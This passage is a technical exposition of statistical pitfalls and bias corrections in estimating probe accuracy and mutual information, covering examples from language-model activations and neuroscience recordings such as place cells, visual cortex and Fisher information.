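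A more sophisticated linear method would not recover the lost accuracy in this setting. As the ridge penalty λ grows, the ridge weights become proportional to the difference between the sample means. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) found that for balanced clusters with equal spherical noise, the error approaches the Bayes-optimal error as λ goes to infinity. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an earlier result of the same kind, for two different training losses and any ratio of samples to dimensions. *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (Mai and Liao, 2019) compared losses for two Gaussian classes more generally and concluded that the plain squared loss is best at every sample size, with or without a ridge penalty.

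When D/N is much larger than d², the accuracy depends almost entirely on d²√(N/D). Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved that if this quantity shrinks to zero, the worst-case accuracy of a closely related classifier falls to 50%, even for classes that an ideal classifier could separate without error. They call the cause noise accumulation. The error in each unit's mean may be small, but the errors add up over thousands of units. If the classes differ in only a few units, discarding the rest greatly improves accuracy. With ten relevant units and 48 samples, the formula gives 92%. Fan and Fan select the units with a t-test and prove that, under certain conditions, it finds all the relevant ones.

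### Effective dimensions

Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and a mean-difference probe loses less accuracy if the class difference lies along a direction of large variation. Raudys replaces D with an *effective dimension*, which is the sum of the squared noise variances over the principal directions, divided by the square of the noise variance along the line between the class means. The distance d becomes the distance between the means in units of the noise standard deviation along that line. When the noise is equal in every direction, the effective dimension is D.

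In Raudys's most favorable example, 100 units have a pairwise correlation of 0.3 and the same class difference. Most of the noise is shared and lies in the same direction as the class difference, so the effective dimension is about 1.05. Five samples per class give an error of 3.2%, compared with the best possible error of 3.0%.

A small change in the correlations reverses this. If they are slightly negative, the sum of the 100 units hardly varies, and a tiny class difference in that sum can still separate the classes with 3% error. But a mean-difference probe trained on 200 samples per class has an error of almost 50%, because the noise in all the other directions outweighs the difference. Raudys confirmed this by simulation. Fisher's linear discriminant, which also estimates the covariances and gives noisy directions less weight, has an error of about 5.8% in both examples. However, its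 performance depends on the full D, and Fan and Fan note that its standard form cannot be used when D exceeds N.

So a score well above 60% from 48 prompts would not contradict the formula. The classes could be further apart than d = 3, or the effective dimension could be far below 4,096. A low score is harder to interpret, because the label may be encoded in a low-variance direction that a mean-difference probe is unlikely to find.

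### Extrapolating from a learning curve

A *learning curve* plots held-out accuracy against the number of training samples. If it is still rising at the largest N, the score is too low as an estimate of what a linear probe could achieve. The formula even suggests a way to estimate the ceiling. If z is the number whose Φ equals the accuracy, then

1/z² = 4/d² + 16D/(d⁴N),

which is a straight line when plotted against 1/N. Its value at 1/N = 0 gives d, and so the best possible accuracy. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, accuracies of 68.2% at N = 200 and 73.8% at N = 400 extrapolate to about 93%.

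The extrapolation is sensitive to small errors in the measured accuracy, though. If the accuracy at N = 400 were 73.0%, the estimated ceiling would be 86%, and if it were 74.5%, the estimated ceiling would be above 99%. Measuring accuracy to within half a point takes several thousand test samples, which an experimenter with 400 training samples seldom has. A learning curve is more reliable for showing that the score hasn't leveled off than for estimating where it will.

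### Converting a score into bits

Many probes output a probability for each label instead of a single label. Their *cross-entropy*, or log loss, is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. Subtracting the cross-entropy on held-out samples from the entropy of the label gives a value in bits.

A probe that predicts a balanced yes/no label correctly 80% of the time, and always gives its chosen label a probability of 80%, has a cross-entropy of 0.72 bits. The label's entropy is 1 bit, so the difference is 0.28 bits, as with the two linked coins. If the probe instead gave its chosen label a probability of 99%, it would be right just as often, but its cross-entropy would be 1.34 bits and the difference would be −0.34 bits. Ignoring the probe and always giving each label a probability of 50% would do better. Averaged over new samples, the difference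 can never exceed the true mutual information. A negative average is therefore a valid lower bound, but it is uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

What does such a number estimate, if not the mutual information itself? Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that fits. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear probes that output probabilities. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can achieve:

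H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of log(1/f[x](y)).

The *V-information*, or usable information, is the reduction in this loss from having access to X:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X),

where ∅ means that the predictor receives no input. The family must include predictors that ignore X, so that having X never hurts. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. With linear predictions of a numerical label and Gaussian noise of fixed size, it equals the familiar R² multiplied by the variance of the label.

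V-information suits probes better than mutual information does because it counts only the information that a given family of predictors can use. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of that information. Decryption increases the usable information, whereas by the data-processing inequality it can't increase mutual information. Similarly, if a label depends on whether two units match (both high or both low), the units carry zero bits of linear V-information about it, and a later layer that computes whether they match would raise this to 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that the amount of usable information depends on the predictor as well as the representation. A value in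 bits therefore needs to be reported with its probe family.

In the two-Gaussian example with d = 3, the mutual information between label and activation is about 0.76 bits. The linear V-information is the same because a linear probe can express the correct probabilities, so any shortfall on new data comes from having too few training samples. With 4,096 dimensions, a mean-difference probe with perfectly adjusted confidence yields about 0.04 bits on new data after 48 training samples and 0.24 bits after 400.

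On the training data, the estimate errs upward. If a logistic probe perfectly separates the training samples, scaling up its weights always brings its training loss closer to zero. No finite weights give the best fit, and the apparent information approaches the full 1 bit, whether the labels are real or random. Without a penalty on the weights, the probe also becomes overconfident on new samples, so its held-out information estimate can be far below zero.

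Xu and colleagues estimate V-information from the same data used to fit the probe. They prove that the estimate is close to the true V-information if the family of predictors is simple enough, and they present this as an advantage over mutual information in high dimensions. But for linear predictors with limited weights, their bound on the error grows with the squared length of the longest activation. That squared length is about 4,096 for 4,096 units of variance 1. For a label coded as +1 or −1, the bound with 48 samples is about 3,300 nats at 90% confidence, and reducing it to 0.1 nats would take about 50 billion samples. Held-out data avoid this problem because the error in estimating the loss of one fixed probe does not grow with the complexity of its family.

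The bits can also be computed for single samples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that these pointwise values can be negative even though V-information itself cannot. A negative value for a prompt means that the predictor would have done better on that prompt without the activation.

### Accuracies that chance can produce

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated 100 data sets of Gaussian noise and randomly divided each into two or four classes. They trained three common kinds of classifier and scored them by cross-validation, using 24 to 500 samples. Although the classes differed only by chance, some two-class accuracies reached 70% or more when samples were small.

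This is scatter rather than bias, as the expected accuracy for labels without information is 50%. If N test predictions are independent guesses among c labels, the probability of at least k correct ones follows from the binomial distribution:

P(k or more) = Σ (N choose i) (1/c)^i (1 − 1/c)^(N−i), with i running from k to N.

Combrisson and Jerbi tabulate the accuracies that a two-class decoder must exceed for significance at the 5% level. The threshold is 70% with 20 samples, 62.5% with 40, 58% with 100 and 53.6% with 500. By their formula, 48 test predictions must include at least 31 correct ones, or 65%. Researchers who only check whether accuracy exceeds 50% could easily report noise as a finding.

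Cross-validated predictions are not fully independent, because the probes from different folds share most of their training samples. *MVPA 7*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, therefore recommends the binomial test for results without cross-validation and a permutation test for results with it. In a permutation test, the analyst repeats the whole procedure many times, shuffling the labels and recording the accuracy each time. The shuffled accuracies form the *shuffled-label null*, which researchers have also computed for probes on language models. If the real accuracy is higher than all of 99 shuffled ones, it is significant at the 1% level.

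Cross-validation can even push scores below chance. *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) discusses below-chance accuracies in data with few samples and weak effects. One cause arises in leave-one-out cross-validation, where each test set is a single sample. With 24 samples of each label, removing one leaves 23 of its label and 24 of the other, so a classifier that had learned only which label is more common would be wrong all 48 times. Folds with equal numbers of each label prevent this. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, a review of cross-validation in neuroimaging, also found leave-one-out estimates unstable and biased.

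### The best of forty layers

Reporting the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upward. For example, a researcher might train a probe on each of 40 layers, test them all on the same 48 samples and report the best score. If no layer contains any information about the label and the 40 scores are independent, the expected best score is 31.4 correct out of 48, or about 65.5%. The best layer has a 70% chance of reaching 31 correct, which would be significant for a layer chosen in advance. Keeping the risk of a false finding below 5% would require a threshold of 35 correct, or 73%.

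Neighboring layers of a network have similar activations, so their scores are far from independent. If the 40 layers behaved like five independent ones, the expected maximum would be about 58%. A larger test set also reduces the inflation. With 1,000 test samples, even 40 independent layers would have an expected maximum of only about 53%. The same inflation arises when researchers search over pairs of layers for the highest similarity between two networks.

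*Nested cross-validation* removes this bias. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues, 2016) describes it as two loops. The outer loop sets aside a test fold. The inner loop divides the remaining samples into folds again and uses only those samples to make every choice. The outer loop then scores the chosen probe once on the test fold. The search may choose different layers for different outer folds, so the resulting accuracy describes the whole procedure, including the search, rather than any particular layer. An analyst who still wants to report the best layer can instead compare its accuracy with results from shuffled data, provided that each shuffle also repeats the search and records the highest accuracy it finds.

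### Tuning and preprocessing

Choosing a penalty, a number of units or a training method by its test score has the same effect as choosing a layer that way. Mari, Henderson and colleagues (2023) provide an example with independent checks in *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 40 people looking at pictures, and trained a classifier to distinguish responses to faces from those to scenes. They added measurements one at a time, up to 100 of 2,322 candidates, and kept the number that gave the best cross-validated accuracy. They also tuned the classifier's settings by cross-validation.

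The final classifier's cross-validated accuracy of 75% overestimated its accuracy on new recordings. It scored 64% on 51 new people and 69% on later recordings from 25 of the original 40. Selection can't explain all of the drop, because the new recordings also came from different people or later dates.

Preprocessing can leak the test labels before any probe is trained. Suppose an analyst has 48 samples of pure noise from 4,096 units and keeps the 20 units that differ most between the two labels. If the selection uses all 48 samples, the chosen units will also tend to differ between the labels in the test folds, even though the probe is never fitted to those folds. By a rough calculation, a mean-difference probe on those 20 units would have a cross-validated accuracy of about 95%, but its accuracy on new samples would be 50%.

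Choosing the units separately within each training fold brings the score back to chance. This is also the only safe way to use Fan and Fan's t-test with cross-validation. Steps that don't use the labels, such as rescaling each unit to the same variance, leak much less, but an analyst can just as easily fit them on the training folds alone.

### Related samples on both sides of a split

A high-dimensional probe memorizes its training samples, which raises the test score whenever a test sample resembles one of them. For example, suppose a dataset contains 48 pairs of paraphrased prompts, with one member of each pair in the training set and the other in the test set. Both members of a pair have the same randomly assigned label. If the noise in their activations has a correlation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 otherwise independent units, these small correlations add up across units, and a mean-difference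 probe classifies 82% of the test prompts correctly. With a correlation of 0.5, it would classify nearly all of them correctly.

A *grouped split* fixes this by keeping all samples that share a source, such as a prompt template, a document or a person, on the same side of the split. Mari and colleagues' 51 new people and Frank's held-out topics are both tests of this kind. More data of the same kind doesn't fix the problem, and neither does a permutation test that ignores the pairs, because shuffling labels individually breaks up the duplication that raised the score.

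A grouped test usually has far fewer independent units than samples. Frank's 48 prompts cover six topics, so the average over held-out topics includes only six tests of whether the probe generalizes to a new topic. If predictions within a topic tend to be right or wrong together, the binomial threshold for 48 independent predictions is too lenient.

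## Tests of corrections for counted neural responses

Scoring a probe on held-out samples removes most of the upward error in its score. Plug-in information estimates have no equivalent safeguard, so neuroscientists who count discrete responses usually compute the biased estimate first and then try to correct it. They can test a correction only on data where they know the true information, such as responses from simulated neurons or from units whose responses don't depend on the stimulus.

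### Subtracting the analytic term

The bias formula of Panzeri and Treves depends on Rₛ, the number of responses that are possible for stimulus s. Counting every response bin as possible overestimates the bias if some stimuli never produce some responses, while counting only the bins that contain data underestimates it, because more trials would have filled more bins. Panzeri and Treves choose a value in between. For each candidate Rₛ, they use Bayes' rule and a simple assumption about the probabilities to calculate how many bins the trials should fill, then pick the candidate whose expected count matches the number actually filled. The assumption is crude, but it affects only the correction term.

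Golomb and colleagues tested the correction on simulated cells of the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. They treated an estimate from a million trials per stimulus as the true value. They then applied the correction to much smaller samples, with about as many response bins as trials, roughly the limit of where they expected it to work. The results were accurate when one number summarized each response. With three numbers, the estimate of the extra information was within 0.05 to 0.1 bits of the correct value, an error of about 10% of the total information.

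With 16 trials per stimulus, the three numbers were limited to 16 joint bins, made by dividing the first number into four ranges and each of the others into two. Bins this coarse merge different responses, and no bias correction can restore the information lost. Panzeri and Treves therefore suggest increasing the number of bins until the corrected estimate stops changing much, as long as there are enough trials.

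### Extrapolating to infinite data

*Quadratic extrapolation* does not require Rₛ. The analyst computes the plug-in estimate from all N trials, repeats it on random halves and quarters of the data, and fits the curve

Î(N) = I + a/N + b/N².

The constant I is the estimate for infinite data. With these three sample sizes, it equals [8Î(N) − 6Î(N/2) + Î(N/4)]/3.

The table shows the results of both corrections for on/off units whose responses don't depend on which of two equally common stimuli is presented, so the true information is zero. The values are exact averages, calculated as in the 200-trial example in the theory of information bias.

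| Average estimate (bits) | 6 units, 100 trials per stimulus | 8 units, 256 trials per stimulus | 8 units, 100 trials per stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Analytic term subtracted, counting only the patterns seen | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Analytic term subtracted, counting all possible patterns | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| Quadratic extrapolation | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

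Six units have 64 possible patterns and eight have 256. When each stimulus has at least as many trials as there are possible patterns, extrapolation and the full analytic term both remove most of the bias. With 100 trials per stimulus and 256 patterns, both fail. The analytic term is larger than the actual bias, so subtracting it gives negative information. Extrapolation fails because the estimates from smaller samples are already close to the ceiling of 1 bit, which makes the curve too flat to show how far the estimate would fall with more trials. The estimates are 0.91, 0.83 and 0.69 bits from 50, 100 and 200 trials in total.

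### Replacing the plug-in formula

The plug-in entropy formula adds −(n/N) log(n/N) for every response that occurs n times in N samples. Paninski's *best upper bound* estimator keeps the sum but replaces these terms with an adjustable number for each count n, including zero. Paninski chooses the numbers to minimize an upper bound on the worst-case error, which combines bias and scatter. The analyst still has to specify the number of possible responses.

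Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek proposed a Bayesian estimator. Such an estimator starts with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each possible set of response probabilities before the data are seen. If the prior treats all sets as equally plausible, a small sample can hardly change the entropy estimate. For 1,024 responses, this prior implies an entropy of 9.39 bits with a standard deviation of only 0.02 bits. Their estimator instead mixes many priors, some favoring very uneven probabilities and others nearly equal ones, and weights them so that all entropy values are about equally plausible at the start. The data then shift the weight among these priors, mainly through how often responses repeat.

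*Entropy and information in neural spike trains* tested the Bayesian estimator on real recordings and on synthetic data modeled on experiments, and found that it performed well even when the data were undersampled. Paninski proved that no estimator can do so for every distribution, so good performance on one kind of recording doesn't guarantee it on another.

### Shuffling trials within a stimulus

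Most of the bias in an information estimate usually comes from H(r|s), the average entropy of the responses r to a single stimulus s. Montemurro, Senatore and Panzeri (2007), in *Tight data-robust bounds to mutual information combining shuffling and model selection techniques*, showed how to cancel nearly all of this bias when the response comes from several neurons.

Their procedure takes all trials of one stimulus and randomly reorders each neuron's responses among those trials, separately for each neuron. Every neuron still responds to that stimulus as often as before, but any tendency of neurons to fire together on the same trial disappears. The estimate is

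Î_sh = Ĥ(r) − Ĥ_ind(r|s) + Ĥ_shuffled(r|s) − Ĥ(r|s).

Here Ĥ_ind is the sum of the neurons' separate entropies, which takes few trials to estimate, and Ĥ_shuffled is the plug-in entropy of the reordered joint responses. Both have the same true value, so with unlimited data they cancel and leave the ordinary formula for information. With limited data, Ĥ_shuffled and Ĥ(r|s) are too low by similar amounts because they are estimated from the same number of trials and similar numbers of patterns, so their errors largely cancel.

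The remaining error comes mainly from Ĥ(r), which is estimated from the trials of all stimuli together, so the method works much better with many stimuli. With 32 stimuli, 256 trials of each, and eight on/off units whose responses don't depend on the stimulus, the plug-in estimate averages 0.80 bits and the shuffling estimate averages almost exactly zero. With only two stimuli and 100 trials of each, the shuffling estimate averages −0.97 bits, a larger error than the plug-in estimate's 0.69. Also applying the analytic correction to its entropies brings the average to −0.11 bits, which is closer to zero than the −0.23 bits from the analytic correction alone.

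In *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) evaluated the analytic term, quadratic extrapolation, Paninski's estimator, the Bayesian estimator and within-stimulus shuffling. Their main recommendation was to combine shuffling with any one of the other four. They reported that this combination has acceptable scatter and is unbiased even when the number of trials per stimulus only equals the number of possible responses.

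Needing one trial per pattern is a large improvement over the plug-in estimate, which needs about 36 times as many trials to reduce its bias to 0.01 bits for eight on/off units and two stimuli. But it still means 256 trials of each stimulus for eight units and over a million for twenty.

### Permuting the stimulus labels

Researchers also use "shuffling" to mean permuting the stimulus labels across all trials, as in a permutation test. Any information the plug-in formula then gives is due to bias, and a simple correction is to subtract it from the original estimate.

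Subtracting the average estimate from permuted stimulus labels gives exactly zero on average for units that ignore the stimulus, even when the sample is very small. But it can underestimate the information in units that do respond. Suppose the first of two stimuli produces eight patterns with equal probability, the second produces eight different ones, and each has 50 trials. Every pattern identifies its stimulus, so the true information and the plug-in estimate are both exactly 1 bit. Permuting the labels spreads each stimulus over all 16 patterns and gives an average estimate of about 0.12 bits. Subtracting this lowers the correct estimate to about 0.88 bits.

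Panzeri and Treves also explained in 1996 that permuting the labels makes more responses possible for each stimulus, and therefore produces more bias than the original data contain. They consider subtracting the permuted estimate valid only if every stimulus can produce every response and the responses are either discrete or the result of simple binning. Smoothing the responses first can affect the original and permuted estimates differently, so the subtraction may remove too little bias.

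### Place cells recorded with calcium imaging

Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, measured how large this overcorrection can be. They studied place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Nine mice ran back and forth on linear tracks in 20-minute sessions while a microscope recorded calcium signals, which the researchers used to estimate when each neuron fired. The average cell was active in only about 27 time bins of 50 milliseconds per session.

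Their main measure was the Skaggs information index, in bits per spike:

SI = Σ pᵢ (rᵢ/r̄) log₂(rᵢ/r̄),

where pᵢ is the share of time the mouse spends in location i, rᵢ is the cell's firing rate there and r̄ is its average rate. A cell that fires equally everywhere scores zero. If the track has 32 equally visited locations, a cell that fires in only one of them scores 5 bits per spike.

A cell that fires once in the whole session also scores 5 bits, wherever the mouse was at the time. Shifting its activity to a random time doesn't change the score, so subtracting the shuffled value leaves zero even for a genuine place cell. Real cells fire more often, but Sheintuch and colleagues found that for short recordings, the shuffled value was almost as large as the original.

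The first of their two new corrections subtracts only part of the shuffled value, and uses a shorter piece of the recording to determine how much. For example, suppose the plug-in estimate is 1.5 bits for the full session and 1.8 bits for half of it, while the shuffled values are 0.5 and 0.9 bits. Halving the data raises the plug-in estimate by 0.3 bits and the shuffled value by 0.4, so the plug-in bias appears to be three quarters of the shuffled value. The corrected estimate is 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5, or about 1.13 bits. Subtracting the full shuffled value would give 1.0 bits.

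Their second correction extrapolates using the curve a + b/(1 + ct), where t is the length of the recording and a is the estimate for infinite data. The plug-in estimate has a maximum, and this curve also stays finite as t approaches zero. The quadratic curve goes to infinity there, so it fits short recordings badly.

One study tested the corrections on 900 simulated place cells with known firing rates at every location, using the movements of real mice. The plug-in estimate was 0.26 bits per spike too high on average. The study also tested the methods on 947 recorded cells, comparing estimates from 20 minutes of data with the plug-in estimate from six sessions joined into two hours.

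| Correction | Average error, simulated cells (bits per spike) | Average difference from two-hour estimate, recorded cells |
|---|---|---|
| Full shuffled value subtracted | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Quadratic extrapolation | +0.18 | +0.09 |
| Part of the shuffled value subtracted | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Bounded extrapolation | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Subtracting the full shuffled value therefore made the simulated estimates too low by almost as much as they were too high without correction. Sheintuch and colleagues point out that the two-hour estimate may itself be slightly too high, which could explain part of the small negative differences for the new methods.

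With the new methods, errors for individual simulated cells still had a standard deviation of about 0.27 bits per spike, about the same as without correction. The methods are therefore much better suited to comparing averages over groups of cells than to ranking single cells. In group comparisons, correction can change a study's conclusions. The plug-in values showed no relation between a place cell's peak firing rate and its information per spike, but both new corrections showed a clear increase. The relation had been hidden because plug-in values are more biased for cells with low firing rates.

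These tests concern one neuron at a time. Sheintuch and colleagues also applied the corrections to cells in the visual cortex of 94 mice, where the two new methods agreed closely. This is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer, because both methods infer the bias from how the estimate changes with the amount of data.

### Assuming that neurons are independent

For thousands of neurons, counting joint responses is hopeless with any of these corrections. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, avoid it by assuming *conditional independence*: once the stimulus is known, one neuron's activity gives no further clue about another's. The probability of a joint response is then the product of the individual neurons' probabilities,

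P(x|s) = P(x₁|s) × P(x₂|s) × … × P(x_D|s),

where x is the pattern of active and silent neurons. For 613 neurons and 32 stimuli, this requires 19,616 firing probabilities. A full table would have 32 × 2⁶¹³ entries.

The sum over all patterns in the information formula still takes too long to compute, so Li and colleagues estimate the information by Monte Carlo sampling. They draw a stimulus, generate a response from the fitted model, compute log[P(x|s)/P(x)], and average this value over 10,000 draws. More draws reduce the scatter in the estimate but cannot correct errors in the fitted probabilities.

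Those errors cause a bias, which Li and colleagues calculate is proportional to S(D + 1)/(2N), where S is the number of stimuli. They count S(D + 1) parameters, so this is the number of parameters divided by twice the number of samples, as in the counting and Gaussian formulas. They correct for the bias by computing estimates from different fractions of the data, fitting a straight line to the estimates against the inverse of the fraction, and extrapolating to infinite data.

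The method's estimates closely matched the true information for simulated neurons, where the true value could be calculated. These neurons really were independent given the stimulus, and the fit used 100,000 stimulus presentations, or about 3,100 per stimulus. The test therefore shows that the Monte Carlo calculation works, but provides little evidence about how the method performs with correlated neurons or small samples.

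Li and colleagues then analyzed 8,991 neurons from a mouse's visual cortex, recorded while the mouse viewed gratings in 32 orientations, which gave a stimulus entropy of 5 bits. Random subsets of 63 neurons were enough on average to halve the uncertainty about the orientation, and with 613 neurons the information came within 1% of 5 bits. The remaining uncertainty fell exponentially, by about 1% per added neuron.

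An information estimate can reach the stimulus entropy even if the neurons do not identify the stimulus. Mölter and Goodhill showed that plug-in estimates do this in large populations because no response occurs twice. The independent model avoids counting joint responses but can produce a similar artifact. Even if a neuron's firing does not depend on the stimulus, its estimated firing probabilities will differ slightly between stimuli by chance, and the model treats those differences as real. Li and colleagues' formula for the exponential decay implies that with Nₛ trials per stimulus, each such neuron would appear to reduce the uncertainty by a fraction of about 1/(4Nₛ), whatever its firing rate.

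With 100 trials per stimulus, the rate is 0.25% per neuron, and about 2,300 neurons that carry no information would bring the uncorrected estimate within 1% of 5 bits. With 25 trials per stimulus, the rate is 1% per neuron, the same as that measured in the visual cortex.

Extrapolation can remove this error while the estimate is well below 5 bits, because using half the trials then makes the estimate noticeably higher. Near the ceiling, half the trials and all the trials both give almost 5 bits, so the fitted line is nearly flat and the correction is small whether or not the information is real. The small corrections that Li and colleagues report throughout are therefore better evidence for the figure of 63 neurons, where the estimate is only 2.5 bits, than for the saturation at 613. Repeating the whole analysis with permuted stimulus labels would directly measure how much of the estimated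 information can come from noise.

The independence assumption can cause an error that more trials would not remove. Suppose 100 neurons are exact copies of one neuron that signals a yes/no stimulus correctly 80% of the time. Together they carry 0.28 bits, the same as one neuron, but assuming independence would give an estimate of nearly 1 bit. Weak correlations can also matter. If all pairs among 613 equally variable neurons had a correlation of 0.01, the variance of their summed activity would be about seven times as large as under independence.

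Li and colleagues found that the model predicted the correlations between neurons well for the gratings. It was less accurate for another recording in which the mouse viewed natural images, and it captured only some of the correlations among 1,485 hippocampal neurons. The model failed most clearly for 53 neurons from a salamander's retina, which responded to a moving bar and had strong correlations that it did not reproduce. Li and colleagues link these correlations to the lower information they found in the retina. But their estimate leaves out the correlations, so it can't show whether the correlations raise or lower the information, and the retinal population was also much smaller than the others.

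### Information that only two neurons together carry

*Synergy* is information available only from the joint activity of two neurons, such as when a label depends on whether they are in the same state. A model that assumes conditional independence is poorly suited to studying synergy, but estimating it from joint counts requires many samples.

In *Finite-sampling bias correction for discrete Partial Information Decomposition*, Koçillari, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of neurons and divided their information into synergy, information unique to one neuron, and *redundancy*, the information that either neuron provides alone. Synergy had the largest upward bias, which grew with the square of the number of possible responses per neuron. The bias in unique information grew linearly with that number, and redundancy had almost no bias.

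Counting parameters gives a rough explanation. If each neuron has R possible responses, the pair has R², so the information in the pair is biased by about (S − 1)(R² − 1)/(2N) nats. The two neurons' separate biases account for 2(S − 1)(R − 1)/(2N) of this, and the remaining (S − 1)(R − 1)²/(2N) goes into the synergy. With two stimuli, 200 trials in total and ten response levels per neuron, this comes to about 0.29 bits of spurious synergy, compared with 0.03 bits of spurious unique information for each neuron.

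Koçillari and colleagues developed corrections based on a similar calculation and tested them on simulations and on recordings of 53,113 neuron pairs from three areas of the mouse brain. They report much more precise estimates of all the components and conclude that studies without such a correction substantially overestimate synergy. *A toolbox for robust estimates of multivariate information from neural data* extends the analysis of this bias from counted responses to Gaussian ones.

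## Tests of estimators for continuous high-dimensional data

The corrections for counted responses work only if some responses occur more than once. Continuous activations never repeat, so their estimators must rely on something else, such as an assumed Gaussian distribution, the distances between samples, or a network trained to recognize true pairs.

### Linear Fisher information

One measure for continuous responses has a bias that a formula can remove exactly, provided the noise is Gaussian. *Linear Fisher information* measures how precisely a linear decoder can tell nearby stimuli apart, such as two gratings at slightly different angles. It is the inverse of the variance of the best linear decoder's estimate of the stimulus:

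I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′,

where f′ lists how fast each neuron's average response changes with the stimulus, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. If two stimuli are dθ apart, I·dθ² equals d², the squared distance between the two average responses in units of the noise. The best linear decoder then tells them apart with an accuracy of Φ(d/2), as with the two Gaussian classes.

The naive estimate Î puts the sample means and the sample covariance matrix into this formula. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, calculated what it gives on average. For D neurons and N trials, half of them with each stimulus, the result is

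average of Î = (N − 2)/(N − D − 3) × [I + 4D/(N dθ²)].

The added term comes from squaring the difference between the two sample means. Its 4D/N is the same squared error that degrades the weights of a mean-difference probe. The factor in front comes from inverting the covariance matrix. By chance, a sample shows too little variance in some directions and too much in others. Halving a variance doubles its inverse, but doubling it only halves the inverse, so these errors make the inverse too large on average. With more neurons, the variance can be underestimated in more directions, and the factor grows without limit as D approaches N − 3.

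Suppose 50 neurons separate two stimuli with d² = 2.2, which allows 77% accuracy, and the experimenter has 100 trials of each stimulus. The naive estimate of d² averages 4.3, which would imply 85% accuracy. If the neurons carried no information, the estimate would average 1.35 and imply 72%.

Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

corrected Î = (N − D − 3)/(N − 2) × Î − 4D/(N dθ²).

In the example, the corrected estimate of d² averages 2.2. Its standard deviation is 0.6 by Kanitscheider and colleagues' variance formula, so a single experiment still gives only a rough value. The variance becomes infinite when N falls to D + 5, and the correction is useless below that. In their main simulations, the corrected estimate was more accurate than cross-validated decoding when there were more trials per stimulus than neurons. With 4,096 units, that means more than 8,192 samples in total.

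Those simulations used 50 neurons with realistic noise and a known true value. A decoder's held-out performance underestimated the information, and it took about 25 trials of each stimulus per neuron to reach 90% of the true value. With 250 trials per stimulus, the corrected estimate was within 11% of the truth and the decoder's was within 24%. The decoder needed 1,000 trials to match the corrected estimate. Kanitscheider and colleagues attribute the difference to data splitting. They had to divide the decoder's trials into three sets, for fitting the weights, deciding when to stop fitting and measuring performance, while the formula uses all the trials for its estimate.

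They also recorded 52 units in a macaque's visual cortex, with 900 trials per stimulus. For two gratings 7 degrees apart, the decoder's training and held-out estimates still differed by 18% with all the trials. The corrected estimate came within 10% of its final value after only 100 trials. The true value is unknown, but the final value lay between the decoder's two estimates, as it should if the correction is right. The correction did worse when they counted spikes for only 50 milliseconds. No neuron fired in 19% of those trials, so the noise was far from Gaussian, and the estimate was biased when there were few trials.

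An analyst with more neurons than trials can still estimate how much information the neurons would carry if they were uncorrelated, because this requires no matrix inversion. Kanitscheider and colleagues give a correction for this estimate too, but the corrected estimate would be too noisy to use with the 48 prompts. With 4,096 independent units that carry no information, the corrected estimate of d² would have a standard deviation of about 8, almost as large as the d² of 9 for two classes three standard deviations apart.

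### Nearest neighbors

Linear Fisher information leaves out anything a linear decoder cannot use. For general dependence between continuous variables, the most popular classical estimators use distances between samples. The best known is called KSG, after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each sample, the analyst finds its k nearest neighbors, using X and Y together, and draws the smallest box around the sample that contains them. The analyst then counts how many samples fall within the box's range of X, whatever their Y, and how many fall within its range of Y. Call these counts n_x and n_y. The estimate in nats is

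Î = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − 1/k − average of [ψ(n_x) + ψ(n_y)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Roughly, then, the estimate is the average of ln[kN/(n_x n_y)].

Suppose there are 1,000 samples of two scalar variables, X and Y, and k = 5. If X and Y are independent and uniformly distributed, a box that holds 0.5% of the samples covers about 7% of each range, so n_x and n_y are both about 71. The ratio kN/(n_x n_y) is then close to 1, and its logarithm is close to zero. If X and Y are closely related, samples with similar X also have similar Y, so both counts might be 10, which gives about 3.9 nats.

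Neither count can be smaller than k, so the estimate cannot go much above ln(N/k), or 5.3 nats in this example. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, proved that these methods need exponentially more samples as the true information grows. They trace the failure to an assumption that samples are spread evenly inside each box. When Y is almost a function of X, the samples lie along a thin line through the box and leave the rest empty. They instead fit a smaller, tilted box to the neighbors, and this method tracked strong relationships between two scalar variables, which KSG underestimated.

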